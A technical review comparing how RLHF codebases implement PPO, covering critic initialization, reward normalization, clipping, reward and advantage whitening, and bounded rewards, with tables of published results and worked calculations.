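Hu and colleagues also criticize TRL for merging the policy and the critic to save memory, arguing that this rules out starting the critic from the reward model. They are right about the old trainer. Its critic shares all the policy's layers except the last, and those layers have to start from the SFT model because they also generate the text. One could copy the reward model's output layer onto the policy, but that layer was trained on the activations of a different network. The criticism does not apply to TRL's replacement trainer, which has a separate critic.

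They also claim that merging can reduce the model's performance, but they report no experiment showing this. The best support for the claim is from Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who got higher reward with a separate critic.

Yao and colleagues say that other recent projects often leave out mixture training and weight averaging. This is true of mixture training in TRL, where neither trainer has an option for it. They cite InstructGPT, rather than a test of their own, as the reason to include both features. Most of their comparisons with other codebases are about speed. They report that training on several GPUs is 6 to 19 times as fast as with Colossal-AI, the library behind ColossalChat, and 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as with a Hugging Face setup.

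NVIDIA's advice about the critic's starting weights agrees with DeepSpeed-Chat's practice and OpenRLHF's list. Users of the old TRL trainer can't follow this advice, while the new trainer leaves the decision to them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the codebases share a source, InstructGPT. Yao and colleagues were reproducing it, and Hu and colleagues cite its paper for the practice. OpenAI never published an ablation of the critic's starting weights.

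By the time the OpenRLHF paper appeared at a conference in November 2025, most of these claims were gone. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRLHF*, no longer have the feature table or the argument about merged critics. They now criticize TRL, DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat for weak coordination between GPUs and slow text generation. They describe NeMo-Aligner and verl, a newer framework, as hard to learn. In place of a count of features they compare the amount of core code:

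| Codebase | Lines of core code |
|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 2,378 |
| OpenRLHF | 8,523 |
| TRL | 19,071 |
| verl | 32,325 |

They also report that PPO on 1,024 prompts took 236.8 seconds with OpenRLHF and 855.09 with DeepSpeed-Chat on identical hardware, a speedup of 3.6 times. The 2024 paper has the same 855.09 seconds for DeepSpeed-Chat with a 7-billion-parameter model, but 471.11 for OpenRLHF. Two separate measurements are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a second, so Hu and colleagues probably reused the old figure. If so, the 3.6 ratio compares a later version of OpenRLHF with an older version of DeepSpeed-Chat.

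### The evidence that PPO works in each codebase

The developers did publish some results on the quality of the trained models:

| Codebase | Trained model | Judge | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, chat | GPT-4 | 50% by definition | preferred to the SFT model 63.52% of the time |
| TRL, replacement | Pythia, 1 billion parameters, Reddit summaries | GPT-4o mini | 33.0% preferred | 64.7% preferred |
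| NeMo-Aligner | chat model | MT-Bench | 7.96 | 8.13 |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | OPT, chat | none | no score | a sample conversation |

OpenRLHF gives the most detail about its result. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 50,000 examples and trained a reward model on about 200,000 comparisons from three public datasets. They then ran PPO on 80,000 prompts, with one pass over each batch of 1,024 responses. They also trained a comparison model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a reward model or a critic. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the SFT model's on 160 prompts. The win rate was 63.52 percent for the PPO model and 60.06 percent for the DPO model, each with a standard error of 3.83 points.

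Both results are well above 50 percent. PPO is about 3.5 standard errors above it and DPO about 2.6, so both methods very likely improved on the SFT model in GPT-4's view. Whether PPO beat DPO is much less clear. The difference is 3.5 points, and if the two estimates were independent, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{3.83^2 + 3.83^2} \approx 5.4 \text{ points.}$$

Both comparisons used the same prompts, so the true standard error could be somewhat smaller, but Hu and colleagues do not report a paired test. The PPO model's answers were also 12 percent longer than the DPO model's, which could have biased GPT-4's judgments. Their claim that PPO outperformed DPO is therefore weakly supported.

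For TRL's replacement trainer, Hugging Face used Huang and colleagues' SFT and reward models and trained the policy on a million sampled summaries. The two percentages in the table add up to 97.7 rather than 100, so they probably come from separate comparisons with the same human-written summaries. The rise from 33.0 to 64.7 percent is large, but Hugging Face reports only one run, and half of Huang and colleagues' runs at this model size failed.

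NeMo-Aligner's gain of 0.17 on MT-Bench is harder to interpret, because a few different grades from GPT-4 could change it noticeably. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10. Raising the average of 160 grades by 0.17 takes about 27 extra points in total, for example one more point on every sixth answer.

Yao and colleagues illustrate DeepSpeed-Chat's quality with a conversation in which the model explains Microsoft to a six-year-old. The conversation shows that training did not destroy the model, but the SFT model might have answered just as well. They measured training time rather than quality. Training a 13-billion-parameter policy through all three stages took 13.6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including 10.8 hours for the PPO stage.

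None of these results isolates the effect of a single trick, because each compares a model trained with PPO to one trained without it. The improvement could come from the reward model, the new prompts, the learning rate or any combination of the tricks. Hu and colleagues credit their tricks and settings for smooth training curves, but they show no run without the tricks. Hugging Face's run also penalized summaries that lacked an end marker. That penalty is off by default, so the 64.7 percent did not come from the trainer's default settings.

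TRL's replacement trainer has no option for reward normalization or a pretraining loss, but its policy still did far better than the SFT model at summarizing Reddit posts. So a PPO run can succeed at that task without either trick. This result doesn't show whether chat training can also succeed without them, or whether they would have improved the summaries.

### The projects in 2026

TRL's PPO trainer is now in `trl.experimental`, which holds features that may change or disappear between releases. NVIDIA has replaced NeMo-Aligner with NeMo RL. A setting from a 2024 tutorial for either project may therefore no longer exist under the same name, or may have a different default.

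OpenRLHF is still developing its PPO code, but it has renamed nearly every option. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, the guide to version 0.10.2, maps the old names to the new ones. For the disputed choices they are:

| Choice | Older flag | Flag in 0.10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize rewards | `--normalize_reward` | `--reward.normalize_enable` |
| Clip rewards | `--reward_clip_range` | `--reward.clip_range` |
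| Do not divide advantages by their standard deviation | `--no_advantage_std_norm` | `--algo.advantage.no_std_norm` |
| Choose the critic's starting weights | `--critic_pretrain` | `--critic.model_name_or_path` |
| Set the weight of the pretraining loss | `--ptx_coef` | none |
| Set the KL coefficient | `--init_kl_coef` | `--algo.kl.init_coef` |
| Put the KL penalty in the loss | `--use_kl_loss` | `--algo.kl.use_loss` |

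The old names no longer work, so the launch command in the 2024 paper fails on this version. The new options cover more of the disputed choices than the 2024 example did. A user can move the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, let its coefficient adapt toward a target, or train the critic alone for some steps before training the policy. The user can also choose another way to estimate advantages, such as GRPO. Two of the three speed tests in the 2025 paper also use GRPO or a related method, while the third, a comparison with DeepSpeed-Chat, uses PPO.

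DeepSpeed-Chat advertised two extras, weight averaging and a pretraining mix, and OpenRLHF 0.10.2 has only weight averaging. The guide explains that the flag for the mix is missing because the mix "was never wired up in the trainer." But the 2024 paper lists the pretraining loss among the tricks that OpenRLHF applies. An older version of the trainer had code for this loss, so the guide's remark probably refers to a later rewrite. If any release accepted the flag but ignored it, users who set the coefficient got ordinary PPO, and an ablation of the mix would have compared two identical setups.

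## Do rewards need to be normalized or clipped?

Two reward models can rank answers equally well and still give scores with very different averages and spreads. Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds. Its average score on the validation summaries was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. PPO uses these scores as rewards, so many developers first bring them into a standard range. They call this normalization, but the word covers several operations with different effects.

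### Four operations

| Operation | Formula | Where the constants come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | $R - \mu_{\text{ref}}$ | the average score of reference responses, computed once before PPO |
| Running normalization | $(R-\mu)/\sigma$ | the mean and standard deviation of the scores so far, which change during training |
| Clipping | $\text{clip}(R, -c, c)$ | the user, who sets the limit $c$ |
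| Reward whitening | $(r_t - m)/s$, sometimes with $m$ added back | the mean and standard deviation of all per-token rewards in the current batch |

A fixed offset affects training the least. Huang and colleagues scored every human-written summary in the SFT dataset and set a bias in the reward model's last layer so that these summaries average 0. This adds the same number to the reward of every finished response, so it doesn't change which one scores higher, and the critic soon learns to predict it. The offset matters only if the code also uses a fixed number as a reward. Huang and colleagues, for example, replace the score with −1 when a summary has no end marker. This is a penalty if ordinary summaries score around 0, but if they scored around −5, the policy could raise its reward by never ending a summary.

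An offset can also differ from prompt to prompt. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes PPO runs with and without subtracting the reward of a baseline response to the same prompt. With the same hyperparameters, the reward improved similarly in both cases. This makes sense because the policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

Reward whitening divides rewards by a different number in each batch, so the critic's predictions have no known scale. This was a problem for Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) in *Don't throw away your value model!*, because they wanted to keep the critic after training and use it to guide the policy's choice of words. That meant adding its predictions to raw rewards, and they had to approximate the conversion between the two scales. The conversion is simple if the developers fixed the normalization constants before PPO and saved them.

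### Normalization changes the KL penalty

Dividing the score by $\sigma$ has a side effect that is easy to miss, because the KL terms stay as they were. Let $K = k_1 + \dots + k_T$ be the total log-ratio of a response. Its total reward after normalization is

$$\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma} - \beta K \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(R - \beta\sigma K\big) - \frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The last term is a constant. The parentheses contain the ordinary reward with a KL coefficient of $\beta\sigma$ instead of $\beta$. Dividing the score by $\sigma$ is therefore the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$ and then scaling the whole reward by $1/\sigma$.

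That overall factor usually matters less, because advantage whitening and Adam both largely cancel it. The value loss shrinks by a factor of $\sigma^2$, which matters mainly if the policy and the critic share a network, since it shifts the balance between their two losses.

The table uses this to convert several recipes' KL coefficients into their equivalents on unnormalized scores. The first two spreads come from Huang and colleagues' reward models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the third is wider and invented.

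| Recipe | $\beta$ as set | $\sigma = 1.4$ | $\sigma = 1.9$ | $\sigma = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF's 2024 example (normalized) | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI's 2019 news summaries (normalized) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| InstructGPT (offset only) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TRL's replacement trainer (raw) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TRL's old trainer (raw, at the start) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

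OpenRLHF's example has a weaker KL penalty than InstructGPT at the narrowest spread and one twice as strong as InstructGPT's at the widest. For these spreads, the twentyfold gap between TRL's old trainer and OpenRLHF's example shrinks to a factor of 5 to 14.

Using raw scores has the opposite problem, because the relative strength of a fixed KL penalty then depends on the spread of the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for every model size, so relative to that spread, their penalty was about 40 percent stronger with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model than with the 6.9-billion one.

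The best argument for normalization is that a value of $\beta$ that worked with one reward model is more likely to work with the next. The argument against it is that the raw scale carries information. Under the loss that trains the reward model, a difference of one point means a predicted 73 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A weak reward model that can hardly tell answers apart gives them similar scores. Normalization stretches these scores to the same spread as a confident model's, which also amplifies the noise in them.

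With a running $\sigma$, the effective KL coefficient can also change during training. If the policy's answers become more alike and $\sigma$ falls from 2 to 1, the KL penalty halves on the raw reward scale. This may happen just when the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested running normalization in TRL with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets, WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic preferences). Standard PPO used $\beta = 0.04$, and a separate variant raised it to 0.12. The percentages in the table are how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred a model's answers to those of standard PPO.

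| Variant | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens, reward −0.45, 42% | 203 tokens, reward 0.05, 42% | 59 tokens, reward 4.4, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, reward 0.25, 50% | 257 tokens, reward 0.74, 50% | 94 tokens, reward 5.5, 50% |
| With running normalization | 128 tokens, reward −0.05, 49% | 249 tokens, reward 0.40, 46% | 82 tokens, reward 5.0, 41% |
| With $\beta = 0.12$ | 120 tokens, reward −0.06, 45% | 250 tokens, reward 0.30, 45% | 97 tokens, reward 5.2, 43% |

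On WebGPT and Stack, normalization and the larger $\beta$ led to almost the same length and similar rewards. The equivalence predicts this if $\sigma$ was about 3. Singhal and colleagues report that $\sigma$ stayed fairly constant but don't give its value. If it was below 1, normalization should have acted like a smaller $\beta$.

A lower reward doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On WebGPT, 98 percent of standard PPO's gain in reward came from writing longer answers, and annotators liked the normalized run's much shorter answers about as much. On Stack and RLCD, they liked the normalized run's answers significantly less. RLCD is the closest to chat, so this is some evidence against simply turning normalization on. However, Singhal and colleagues tuned their settings for standard PPO, and a smaller $\beta$ might have closed the gap.

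### What clipping does to the incentive

Clipping changes the reward in a way that no fixed $\beta$ can reproduce. Suppose the running mean is 1, the standard deviation is 2, and the code clips normalized scores at 3. Two answers with raw scores of 7 and 9 have normalized scores of 3 and 4, but clipping reduces the 4 to 3, so both answers get the same score.

Suppose the policy can move from the first answer to the second only by drifting 5 nats further from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the extra penalty is 0.5. Without clipping, the move gains $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the policy will learn to make it. With clipping, the score does not rise and the move loses 0.5, so the policy stays where it is. This is what a developer wants if the very high scores mostly come from flaws in the reward model, but if they come from excellent answers, clipping removes the incentive to write them.

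Together with a KL penalty, clipping also limits how far the policy can usefully drift. With scores between $-c$ and $c$, no policy can have an average score more than $2c$ above the reference model's. A policy that improves on the reference model after the penalty must therefore satisfy

$$\beta \cdot \text{KL} \le 2c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{KL} \le \frac{2c}{\beta}.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, a limit of 3 allows up to 60 nats, and a limit of 0.3 allows only 6. Without a KL penalty there is no such bound, because clipping removes the gain from scores above the limit but doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model.

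The bound also assumes that the limit is fixed on the raw scale, but running normalization moves it. If the policy improves until the mean raw score rises from 1 to 5, while the standard deviation stays at 2, a normalized limit of 3 corresponds to a raw score of 11 instead of 7. The answer with a score of 9 used to earn the same reward as the answer with 7, but now it earns more. Clipping after running normalization may therefore slow the exploitation of a reward model without stopping it.

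### The tests in "Secrets of RLHF"

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested these operations on a chat model. They started with OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with extra training on Chinese text, and fine-tuned it for two epochs on a million instruction examples, 600,000 of which had several turns.

Professional annotators compared 39,000 pairs of answers, 31,000 for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness. Zheng and colleagues trained the reward model on 30,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation and testing. The PPO prompts came from a set of 20,000 about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. Each round sampled 128 responses, and each gradient step used 32. The critic started from the reward model. The learning rates were $5\times10^{-7}$ for the policy and $1.65\times10^{-6}$ for the critic,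 and $\lambda$ was 0.9. To save compute, they ran most comparisons on a random subset of the Chinese data and stopped them once the differences were clear enough.

With plain PPO, the reward rose and the losses converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. They looked for measurements that would reveal it during training and found three:

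- the KL divergence from the SFT model;
- the average length of the responses;
- perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own text.

A collapsed policy wrote longer responses with lower perplexity and a larger KL divergence. Its scores also developed a long tail, which may not be visible in the average reward.

Zheng and colleagues then compared three treatments of the score. One of them, reward scaling, divided the score by a running standard deviation without subtracting a mean. The training curves looked the same with and without scaling, and the policy still collapsed. Engstrom and colleagues, by contrast, needed reward scaling to get their best results on simulated robots. The equivalence between $\sigma$ and $\beta$ may explain why scaling made no visible difference for Zheng and colleagues. They introduce the KL penalty only in a later set of comparisons, so these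 runs probably had none. Without a KL penalty, dividing every score by $\sigma$ changes only the overall scale, and Adam largely cancels that change.

The other two treatments combined normalization with clipping, at several limits, and did make training more stable. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, the policy changed less than with plain PPO, but its KL divergence and response length were still rising when the run ended, so Zheng and colleagues expect it to collapse eventually. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this limit clips about 76 percent of them, and the reward mostly indicates whether an answer is above or below average.

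Looser clipping limits led to higher rewards later in training and larger changes to the policy, but the higher rewards did not correspond to better answers in manual evaluation. Because the rewards did not show which limit was best, Zheng and colleagues recommend a loose limit combined with other constraints, especially a KL penalty. Clipping the advantages had similar effects, but they prefer to clip the rewards.

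They also tried combinations, two of which converged. One used reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and the other normalized and clipped both rewards and advantages. Operations on the advantages and on the value loss seemed to conflict, so the team advises against mixing many of them. A developer who turns on every stabilizing option in a library could end up with a less stable run.

The final recipe from Zheng and colleagues, PPO-max, normalizes and clips the reward model's scores using the mean and variance of past rewards, then adds the KL penalty. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62 percent of the time and the SFT model 5 percent, and called the rest ties. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. But PPO-max has many components, and Zheng and colleagues report no win rate for a version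 without normalization. They also say they aimed for stability more than final performance. So their evidence for normalization and clipping is steadier training curves at one model size.

### Reward whitening and the length of summaries

Huang and colleagues directly tested how reward whitening affects quality by training their Pythia policies (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four seeds each) with and without it. The policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and these beat the human-written ones less often.

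The shorter length may explain the lower win rate, since longer summaries won more often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length relative to the human-written ones, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well, though the main plot shows only one seed of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. So whitening probably had little effect on the quality of a summary of a given length, but a developer who wanted to win head-to-head comparisons would still have done better without it.

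Huang and colleagues do not explain why whitening shortened the summaries. One possible cause is the shift that OpenAI's whitening function gives every token, although the following calculation is not in their paper and they did not test it. With a batch mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, the function turns each reward $r_t$ into

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

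The first part, $r_t/s$, scales the score and the KL terms equally, so it doesn't change their relative weight. The second part is a constant added to every token's reward. It would be zero if the function added back $m/s$ instead of $m$.

For example, a batch might contain two answers to the question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris." Both have a score of 1 and, for simplicity, no KL penalty. The eight tokens have an average reward of $m = 0.25$ and a standard deviation of $s \approx 0.433$, so each token's reward shifts by $0.25 \times (1 - 2.309) \approx -0.327$.

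| Answer | Tokens, with end marker | Rewards before | Total before | Rewards after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | −0.327, 1.982 | 1.65 |
| The capital is Paris. | 6 | five times 0, then 1 | 1 | five times −0.327, then 1.982 | 0.35 |

The answers had equal rewards before whitening, but now the short one has almost five times the reward. Each extra token lowers the reward by 0.327, so PPO will train the model to produce the end marker sooner.

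For real summaries the effect is smaller. If every summary in a batch has 30 tokens and a score of 4.5 (the score in one of Huang and colleagues' examples), then $m = 0.15$, $s \approx 0.81$, and the shift is about −0.036 per token. Ten extra tokens then lower the total reward by about 0.3 points on the original score scale.

The sign of the shift can also change. If both answers about Paris had a score of −1, each token would gain 0.327 and the long answer would get the higher total reward. This could well happen early in training, because an SFT model's summaries often score below the human-written ones, whose average is 0. On one Reddit post, a sample from an SFT model scored −3.4 and one from a PPO model scored 2.9. Whitening could then favor longer summaries at first and shorter ones later. All of this assumes that the code leaves out the padding after the end marker. Otherwise every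 response gets the same number of shifts, as in OpenAI's 2019 code.

To keep rewards on a steady scale and avoid the problem, a user could divide by $s$ without subtracting anything. This ablation gives no reason to change TRL's default, which leaves reward whitening off.

### Bounded rewards

Later work has looked for better ways to limit high scores than a hard clip. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper bound, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with one that the reference model wrote for the same prompt:

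$$R_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation. The result is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer. By default PAR averages this over ten reference answers, although using just one worked about as well.

PAR amounts to a KL penalty that becomes stricter as the score rises. Where the logistic curve has slope $g$, one more point of raw score adds only $g$ to the reward, so the KL coefficient on the raw scale is $\beta/g$. Fu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$, which gives:

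| Score above the reference answer | PAR reward | Slope $g$ | KL coefficient on the raw scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.75 |

Some evidence supports this distrust of high scores. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted preferences with the judgments of DeepSeek-V3, another language model. The two rose together until the predicted preference reached about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened.

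They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using several versions of the reward. After one epoch, DeepSeek-V3 compared each model with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and graded its answers on MT-Bench:

| Reward | Win rate against SFT | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
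| Raw score | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running normalization | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping at one running standard deviation from the mean | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Position between the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

In one of these complete failures, a policy trained on raw scores was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". OpenRLHF's two options, running normalization and clipping, did not help here.

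The moving limit probably explains the result for clipping. Fu and colleagues clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean, so the ceiling rose along with the policy's scores. In a separate test, they used a fixed ceiling, such as a raw score of 5. Lowering that ceiling reduced reward hacking, and so did raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

The KL penalty may account for part of the other differences too. A coefficient of 0.005 is a tenth of what Huang and colleagues used, and dividing the reward by a standard deviation of 1 or 2 barely strengthens the penalty. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model gave validation scores from about −3 to 12, a range almost eight times their standard deviation. With such scores, rescaling by the minimum and maximum strengthens the KL penalty almost eight times as much as ordinary normalization. A fairer comparison would tune $\beta$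 for each version of the reward. The table shows that bounded rewards can keep a run with a very weak KL penalty from failing, but it doesn't show that they work better than the raw score with a well-chosen penalty.

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with raw scores on four base models, using about 43,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. With raw scores, Gemma2-2B's win rate declined gradually, Gemma2-9B's fell to zero, and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. PAR prevented all three failures. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward. Even where PAR helped, it barely improved a run's best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

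The critic may be the reason, because its squared-error loss reacts strongly to very large rewards. Fu and colleagues saw a steadier value loss with PAR, and PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Their supporting theorem bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but at their setting of $\gamma = 0.999$ that bound is a million, which is too loose to explain the effect. A simpler and better argument is that a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

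Two papers on other kinds of training report that training can fail if rewards are not clipped or scaled properly. *ConfClip* (2025) weights the reward by the model's confidence in its answer. Without clipping, the model soon produced only wrong answers, perhaps because low confidence reduced the penalty for them. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) adds rewards for an agent's intermediate steps, and several ways of scaling them could make training collapse. Both methods combine several signals whose relative sizes matter. A chat model trained with PPO usually has only the score and the KL terms to balance, and $\beta$ already does that.

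Whether a chat model needs a bounded reward may depend mostly on its reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested bounded rewards with GRPO by normalizing the scores within each group of answers to a prompt, then squeezing them to between −1 and 1 with tanh. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the best checkpoint before collapse then came at step 950 instead of step 550. Its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the score corrected for style, which includes length, fell from 46.6 to 45.8.

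With a 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training remained stable when the developers removed the reward shaping, the KL penalty and another stabilizing trick all at once. The ArenaHard score rose from 90.0 to 91.0, or from 89.1 to 89.4 with the style correction. They recommend adding such tricks only when a run shows signs of instability.

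## Does advantage whitening matter?

Advantage whitening comes after GAE and before the policy loss. It replaces each advantage with

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages of all tokens in a batch, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the answer "It is Paris" is the whole batch, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.5:

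| Token | Advantage | After subtracting 0.3 | After dividing by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| is | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Paris | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| end marker | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The advantage of "It" went from slightly positive to negative, so the update will make that token less likely instead of more likely. The subtraction changed the sign, while the division only doubled every number.

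### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes advantage normalization as a way to control the effective learning rate and the variance of the gradient. This is true of plain gradient descent, where doubling the advantages doubles the step. But chat models usually train with Adam, which divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so doubling the advantages leaves the step unchanged. PPO's clipping doesn't depend on the scale of the advantages either, because it acts on the probability ratio.

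However, Adam cancels only a scale factor that stays constant across steps. At its usual settings, it estimates the gradient's size by averaging over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so one batch with unusually large advantages still produces an unusually large step. Whitening prevents this by giving the advantages in every batch the same spread.

Gradient clipping is another exception, because the scale of the advantages determines which batches get clipped. Many codebases shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit such as 1. If raw advantages with a standard deviation of 0.1 produce a gradient with a norm of 0.3, it passes unchanged. Whitening multiplies that norm by ten, to 3, and the code then cuts it to 1.

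The division also matters if another loss trains the same weights, as the value loss does in TRL's old trainer. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, whitening doubles the policy loss but doesn't change the value loss, which has the same effect as halving the value loss's weight. The same applies to a pretraining loss or a KL penalty in the loss. A coefficient that worked for one of these terms with whitening may be far too large or too small without it.

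### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting a constant $b$ from every advantage has no effect on the average gradient in the simplest case. For a token sampled from the current policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

If every token is pushed down each time it is sampled, the pushes cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled token. The change of sign for "It" is therefore noise from a single sample and averages out over many samples.

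Adding a constant to every token's reward, as OpenAI's reward whitening does, is different, because it changes the incentive to write long answers.

Although the subtraction doesn't change the average gradient, it can make the gradient less noisy. Suppose the critic's predictions are too low by 3 points everywhere and $\lambda = 1$. Every advantage is then 3 points too high, and PPO raises the probability of nearly every token it sampled, good or bad. Subtracting the batch mean removes this error. Whitening is therefore most useful when the critic is inaccurate, for example early in training.

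The argument assumes that the loss sums over tokens, but many implementations average over each response's length first, as the policy loss in the four-token example does with its factor $1/T$. The length depends on the tokens sampled later, so the cancellation fails. Subtracting $b$ then adds the term

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

to the objective. With $b = 0.3$, a response of two tokens effectively loses 0.15 points and a response of six tokens only 0.05, so the policy has an incentive to write longer answers. If $b$ is negative, the incentive is to write shorter ones. The subtraction can also correct a length bias, if the mean came from an error in the critic that already favored short answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked the PPO loss in five repositories, including TRL and OpenRLHF, and found that all five divided by response length.

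Clipping also interferes after the first gradient step on a batch, because the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies to the ratio.

### Minibatch, GPU or whole batch

The derivation also requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled token, but a batch mean includes that token's own advantage. In a large batch this hardly matters, while in a small one it can remove most of the signal. Suppose a second answer, to another prompt, has advantages that are the exact negatives of the first answer's. The two answers are on different GPUs, and the code can whiten them separately or together:

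| Whitening | First answer | Sum | Second answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, −0.4, 1.0, 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.2, 0.4, −1.0, −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Separately on each GPU | −0.2, −1.4, 1.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2, 1.4, −1.4, −0.2 | 0 |
| Over both GPUs | 0.34, −0.69, 1.71, 0.69 | 2.06 | −0.34, 0.69, −1.71, −0.69 | −2.06 |

The first answer did better than the critic predicted, and the second did worse. Whitening each answer separately removes this difference and keeps only the differences between tokens within each answer.

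The effect is weaker with several responses per GPU, but the mean is still noisy. If the average advantages of different responses are independent, the standard error of the mean is 50 percent of their standard deviation with 4 responses, 18 percent with 32, and 4 percent with 512. The number of responses matters more than the number of tokens because tokens in the same response tend to have similar advantages, especially when $\lambda$ is close to 1.

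Zheng and colleagues whitened within each minibatch of 32 responses, whereas Hu and colleagues compute the statistics across all GPUs. With minibatch statistics, a response's whitened advantages depend on which other responses share its minibatch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the noise of minibatch statistics as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on an algorithm for games, describes an alternative for small batches, which is to estimate the standard deviation with a moving average over past updates.

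Computing advantage statistics from more answers does not always work better. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school maths, updating on only a selected subset of the sampled answers. Statistics from the selected answers worked better than statistics from all of them. The selection picks answers with very different rewards, so the mean of the full batch differs from the mean of the answers used in the update.

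### An ablation on chat and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whitening in PPO for chat in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They started from DeepSpeed-Chat's code and left out the pretraining loss. For chat, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). They also trained CodeLlama 34B on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, which use test cases to check whether a program is correct.

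The ablation starts with a batch size of 64 and no whitening, then adds whitening, a larger batch, and a moving reference model, one at a time in that order. The reference model is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, so it slowly follows the policy. Unlike DeepSpeed-Chat's weight averaging, this averaging changes the KL penalty.

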